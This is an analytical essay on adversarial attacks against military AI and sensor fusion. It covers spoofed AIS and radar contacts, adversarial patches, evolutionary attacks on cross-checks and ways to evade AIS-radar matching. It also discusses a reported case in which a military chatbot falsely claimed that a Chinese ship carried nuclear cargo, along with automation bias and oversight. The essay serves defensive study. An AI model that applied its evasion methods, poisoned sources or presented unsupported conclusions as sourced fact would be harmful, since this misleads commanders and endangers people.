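| Altered pixels on the radar and AIS displays | 0.499 | 0.323 | 35% | 0.54 |
| Patch seen by the camera only | 0.254 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| One false AIS or radar signal | 0.513 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Three false signals | 0.645 | 0.514 | 20% | 0.69 |
| Five false signals | 0.622 | 0.444 | 29% | 0.64 |

The 100% for spoofing holds only when the attacker sends a single false signal. With three, the cross-check removes a fifth of the squared error, and the false contacts keep an average confidence of 0.69, well above the 0.3 at which the detectors report a vessel. Walter and colleagues write that more false contacts give the checks more information to use. That fits the small improvement from three signals to five but not the large change from one to three. That change probably occurs because, when there are several false signals, a false AIS contact and a false radar contact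 can land close enough to confirm each other.

The 35% depends on the choice of measure, because squaring gives large errors more weight. By average absolute error, the cross-check cut the loss by only 23%, from 0.69 to 0.54. For this attack the researchers used an evolutionary program to raise the confidence of the radar and AIS models together, so the false contacts could again support each other. The program keeps and recombines the most successful of 50 altered pictures over up to 500 rounds.

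Compressing the picture as a JPEG file, a much simpler defence that discards fine detail, did better on the same attack, cutting the squared error by 61%. Its results varied more between scenarios, and Walter and colleagues point out that compression can also erase a distant boat only a few pixels wide. It also does nothing against a false AIS message. Walter and colleagues suggest using existing defences together with the cross-checks, which seems right given these numbers.

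The patch attack gave the clearest result. The attackers had full access to the camera model and made it report vessels that weren't there. Retraining that model on 197 additional patches cut the squared error by about a fifth, while the cross-check cut it to zero, probably because neither radar nor AIS had a contact at the same place. But the score was exactly zero in every trial also because the penalties were large, since three failures at 0.3 each reduce any contact that started below 0.9 to zero.

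In 300 scenarios without an attack, the cross-check reduced the squared error on genuine contacts from 0.171 to 0.121. Confidence rose for most real vessels, but not all. The errors had a range of 0.77, so at least one genuine reading ended at about 0.23 or lower, below the detectors' threshold.

The study's largest gap for reconnaissance is that every attack added a vessel and none hid one. A decoy buoy with well-placed AIS messages deceived a basic fusion system, which led the team to add the size check. The paper gives no separate score for the improved system against that decoy. The team also injected the false AIS and radar signals into recorded scenarios instead of transmitting them at sea. The statistical tests make chance a very unlikely explanation for the improvements, but all the data comes from one boat on one test range.

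### RAND's case for mixing sensors, and the Uber crash

Zhang and colleagues at RAND reach a similar recommendation from a military example. In their scenario, American forces search for a valuable enemy asset with EO imagery, SAR and SIGINT. People can look at only a small share of the data, so a model examines each feed, a fusion system compares the detections, and analysts review its output.

The argument for mixing sensors is that a printed patch that fools a camera model changes neither the radar echo nor the radio signals. An adversary who can't break into the network would need three separate deceptions in the same place at the same time, which RAND judges significantly harder than one. RAND's 2022 claim that attacks of this kind were limited to a single modality was too strong, because in 2021 Cao and colleagues had published their work on an altered traffic cone that deceived both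 camera and lidar.

RAND's experiments tested each sensor separately, and it did not build or test a fused system. To extend its results to fusion, it relied on research into combining models, a road accident, and an interview with an expert at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had lidar, radar and a camera. According to the US accident investigators, whose report RAND analyses, the area was adequately lit, but the camera did not detect her until two seconds before impact. The software had been receiving detections for at least 5.6 seconds before impact. In that time it reclassified her at least six times, each time deleting the record of where she had been. When it classified her as "other", it assumed that she was standing still.

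At least six changes in 5.6 seconds leave an average of 0.8 seconds or less between them. Suppose each sensor reading has an error of half a metre. A speed calculated from two readings that are $T$ seconds apart then has an error of about

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\times 0.5}{T}\ \text{metres per second},$$

which is 0.13 over the full 5.6 seconds and 0.88 over 0.8 seconds. A person walks at about 1.4 metres per second. With the full record, the software could easily have calculated that she was crossing into the car's path. With the shortened one it could barely distinguish walking from standing.

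RAND draws two lessons. First, an unusual object can defeat several sensors at once. By RAND's count, two of the three sensors failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would also have failed. Second, software should keep a running model of every object and attach new detections to it, however those detections are classified.

The crash supports the second lesson much better. The car relied on whichever sensor had reported most recently, instead of fusing its sensors or taking a vote among them. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changed, and the investigators reported that the updated version would have prevented the collision. Nobody had attacked the car, so the case shows how a fused system can fail but not how often an adversary could cause such a failure.

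An adversary could still exploit the same fault by giving a ship an appearance that makes a classifier alternate between "cargo" and "fishing vessel". The tracker would lose the ship's history at each change, even though no sensor missed the ship. But a tracker that ignores class entirely is easier to hijack, so it should still compare measured properties such as length.

### Checking AIS against radar, cameras and radio

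This kind of comparison is most routine in ship tracking. An AIS message without a radar echo may indicate a ghost ship, and an echo without a message may indicate a dark vessel.

Detector errors produce both signs without any deceit. Paltrinieri and colleagues reported F1 scores of 85.7% on sharp radar images and 79.6% on images with ten-metre pixels. If misses and false alarms are equally common, an F1 of 79.6% means the detector finds about 80 of every 100 ships and adds about 20 false echoes. Suppose 90 of the 100 ships broadcast truthfully and the other ten are dark.

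| | Sharp images | Ten-metre pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Echoes without an AIS message | 23 | 28 |
| Of these, real dark vessels | 9 | 8 |
| Truthful AIS messages without an echo | 13 | 18 |

In the coarser images, more than two-thirds of the supposed dark vessels don't exist, and 18 real ships that report truthfully appear not to exist. An analyst can still use such a list to decide where to point a better sensor, but it would be reckless to treat each entry as proof of wrongdoing.

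A false position can also match an unrelated ship by chance. If ships are scattered at random, with an average of $\lambda$ per square kilometre, the probability that at least one is within $r$ kilometres of the false position is $1-e^{-\lambda\pi r^2}$.

| Traffic | Tolerance of 500 metres | Tolerance of 2 kilometres |
|---|---|---|
| One ship per 100 square kilometres | 0.8% | 12% |
| One ship per 4 square kilometres | 18% | 96% |

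In open water, an AIS message invented at random would usually fail the check, but in a crowded strait it may match a real radar echo by chance. A careful adversary can create a match deliberately by placing the false ship beside a real one. Software can counter this by letting each echo confirm only one message. One message is then left unmatched, which shows that something is wrong but not which of the two is false.

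Size helps to choose between them, within limits. On the ten-metre images, length measurements were off by 18% on average, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 23% if the errors are normally distributed. A rule that flagged any ship whose measured length differed from its broadcast length by more than 25% would flag 27% of ships that broadcast their true length. A 50% threshold would flag under 3% of them, but a 120-metre ship could then pass as a 200-metre tanker. That threshold would still catch a buoy if the image were sharp enough to measure one.

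Optical images give better evidence of a vessel's type, since an analyst can see the deck, the cargo and the wake. But an adversary can use weather forecasts to plan movements under cloud.

Radio emissions add information that neither kind of image provides. A ship that switches off its AIS transponder may leave its navigation radar running, and a receiver can take a bearing on it. At a range of 50 kilometres, a bearing error of two degrees makes the position uncertain by about 1.7 kilometres to each side. This is too coarse to distinguish neighbouring ships in a strait, but good enough to expose an AIS message that places the ship in another bay. A simple decoy buoy has no navigation radar, so a supposed tanker under way at night without radar emissions is suspicious. The adversary can respond by fitting a transmitter to the buoy, or by ordering a real ship to switch off everything.

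### What the checks cost

The most obvious drawback of cross-checking is delay. Walter and colleagues measured an average processing time of 0.28 seconds with their cross-checks and 0.10 seconds without them, using unoptimised code. The longer time hardly matters to a ship but may matter to a drone. An attacker could also try to exhaust the processor by filling the display with false contacts, a possibility the team left for later work.

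Waiting for another sensor takes far longer. By the time the next radar satellite passes, the ship may be tens of miles away. The new image may show many ships, and the software has to work out which one it was asked to check. A commander can act on one source now or wait for a second. An adversary who wants a quick decision will prefer to send the false report when no satellite is due.

When coverage has gaps, software has to distinguish a sensor that covered the ship's position and detected nothing from one that could not have detected the ship. Walter and colleagues handle this by expecting a radar contact only for vessels within range and large enough to detect. Applying the same rule to satellite images requires a record of the area each image covered, its resolution, and the amount of cloud. Without that record, the software cannot distinguish an anchorage hidden by cloud from an empty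 one.

Sources also disagree for innocent reasons, so a disagreement is weaker evidence of deception in waters where disagreements are common. In April 2026, about three-quarters of the vessels that Windward identified off Bandar Abbas were not transmitting on AIS. When so many ships are not transmitting, a missing signal is almost no evidence against any one of them. A state can therefore weaken cross-checking for everyone by jamming a whole region, without having to fake a convincing ship.

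What remains after the software has done its comparisons is a pile of conflicts for people to settle.

### The Chinese ship

The best-known recent case of a person catching a machine's error is the near-boarding of the Chinese merchant ship, which involved no attack on the AI system. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the false claim about nuclear cargo had circulated across the US military in the spring.

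The chatbot made the claim in answer to an analyst's question about intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii. According to The Times of Israel's *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged 'nuclear' cargo*, CNN could not establish what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. That distinction may matter less than it seems, since a former senior official, whom Hindustan Times quotes from CNN, described the internal tools as mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick". The ship's destination is also uncertain. The Times of Israel says the supposed components were going to Iran, while an AFP report in The Straits Times says CNN did not specify where the ship was bound.

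The claim was separated from its evidence in two steps. First, the chatbot merged intercepted signals with public material and presented its own conclusion in place of what each source had recorded. A reader with the manifest and the intercepts side by side could have checked which of them mentioned nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to format the report, which ended up "formatted like any other", in the words of The Maritime Executive. Commanders had no reason to suspect that a chatbot had produced the report's central claim.

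The format did damage here because people trust a standard intelligence report, assuming that somebody followed certain steps to produce it. Software can now produce a report that looks the same without anyone having followed those steps.

Officials discovered how the analyst had made the report only when armed personnel were already preparing to board. Arab48's *هلوسة الذكاء الاصطناعي كادت أن تتسبّب بتحرّك أميركي ضدّ سفينة صينية* (2026), which also relies on CNN, adds that experienced analysts returned to the original material and found nothing in it to support the nuclear claim. That account is second-hand but plausible, because having more officers reread the well-formatted report would hardly have exposed the error.

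TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that there is no public information on how anyone verified the report before it reached the people preparing the operation, and that the analyst may not have realised that the chatbot's interpretation was wrong. The check that worked was the last one available. If officials had required each claim to link to its source passage, someone could have made the same comparison at a desk before anyone ordered an aircraft to take off.

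CNN's sources described a mistake by the model, and no account of the incident reports a planted document, a false signal or an intrusion. The case is still evidence about attacks, because an adversary who got a false cargo record into the chatbot's sources would have benefited from every later step. A deliberate attack would be harder to catch in one respect, because analysts who went back to the original material would find the nuclear components listed in the planted record and would have to ask where that record came from.

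### Whether reviewers notice

One of CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened in the intelligence agencies before the one involving the ship, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*. Several sources said that younger analysts, who are used to these tools, are more likely to trust them without enough questioning, and some older officials blamed pressure to publish faster. These are impressions from anonymous people, some of whom may have reason to prefer the old methods.

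Experiments support part of this worry. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had volunteers do a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually but not always right. Those with the aid missed more of the events that it failed to announce, and also followed its wrong advice when reliable instruments contradicted it. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a national security identification task. Those with the least experience of AI slightly distrusted it, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If that pattern holds for analysts, a short introductory course could make some of them worse reviewers. Neither experiment used professional intelligence analysts, who have training and more at stake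 but also much less time per item.

Even well-trained reviewers can check only so much in the time they have. The US campaign against Iran struck about 340 targets a day by official figures. If tracing each one back to its sources took a reviewer ten minutes, a figure assumed here for illustration, the work would take 57 hours a day, or about seven people on eight-hour shifts. Even an hour per target would need only 43 people, which an armed force could staff. But officials say Maven processes 6 million pages of text daily, and reading those at one minute a page would take 12,500 people. Careful human review is therefore practical for the few conclusions that lead to force, near the end of the process, but not for the incoming material, where false data enters.

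In RAND's scenario, analysts review positive detections. This catches decoys and invented cargo, but a ship that the system misses never reaches a reviewer. The only way for people to find such misses is to look at material that the system has dismissed. Suppose it dismisses 10,000 images a day, an attack has hidden a ship in 20 of them, and analysts re-examine 100 chosen at random. The chance that they pick at least one of the 20 is

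$$1-0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$$

on the first day and about 87% within ten days, if the attack continues at the same rate and they recognise the ship when they see it. An attack that hides one ship on one day would almost certainly escape.

RAND also says that the time needed to detect an attack is highly variable because detection depends on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts. Once an attack is detected, RAND expects a countermeasure to take days or weeks to develop and a software update to take hours to install. Spending money on faster patches therefore helps little if nobody looks at the discarded images.

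### Who checks the checkers

Three Democratic senators asked for an outside investigation of the ship case. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons want inspectors general, the watchdogs inside US government departments, to have unrestricted access to the records. Their letter also cites reports that an AI targeting platform used outdated geographical data in a strike on Minab, in Iran. The material the senators released does not independently establish either failure.

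Accounts differ on who or what was at fault in that strike, which hit an elementary school and killed more than 150 people. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blame humans. People and software could both be at fault, because people have to keep a target database up to date and software will reproduce an old entry as readily as a new one. In The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, says a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also says that targeting declined as a profession over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. Requiring a human to check every target does little good if the military no longer trains people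 to do it.

No standard can ensure that published intelligence contains no AI-generated errors, as the senators want. A more realistic standard would require analysts to mark which sentences came from a model and attach the source for each. The Maritime Executive reports that there are no standard joint guidelines for catching AI errors in choosing targets, and CNN's experts said that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards.

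Armed forces can also test how a system behaves under attack before an enemy attacks it. In 2025 DARPA began SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), a programme that aims to build a team to attack AI-enabled military systems under operational conditions, as an adversary would. RAND's argument for fusion lacks this kind of test. However, SABER's announced focus is autonomous ground and air vehicles. A comparable exercise for a platform like Maven would have to include the analysts and introduce false documents and signals during an ordinary shift, because a test of the models alone would not have revealed what went wrong with the Chinese ship.

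An undetected attack could also damage relations between governments. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), commissioned by the British foreign ministry, examines how attacks on military AI could affect credibility, escalation, trust and attribution. It argues that earlier research on AI and strategic stability has mostly considered systems that work, with little attention to the effects of disrupting or manipulating them.

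Attribution may be the hardest of these problems in a system that fuses many sources. If US forces had boarded the Chinese ship and found ordinary cargo, Washington would have had to explain that a chatbot had made a mistake, and Beijing would have had little reason to believe it. If investigators had then found a forged manifest among the chatbot's sources, they would also have had to work out whether Iran, China or somebody else had put it there.
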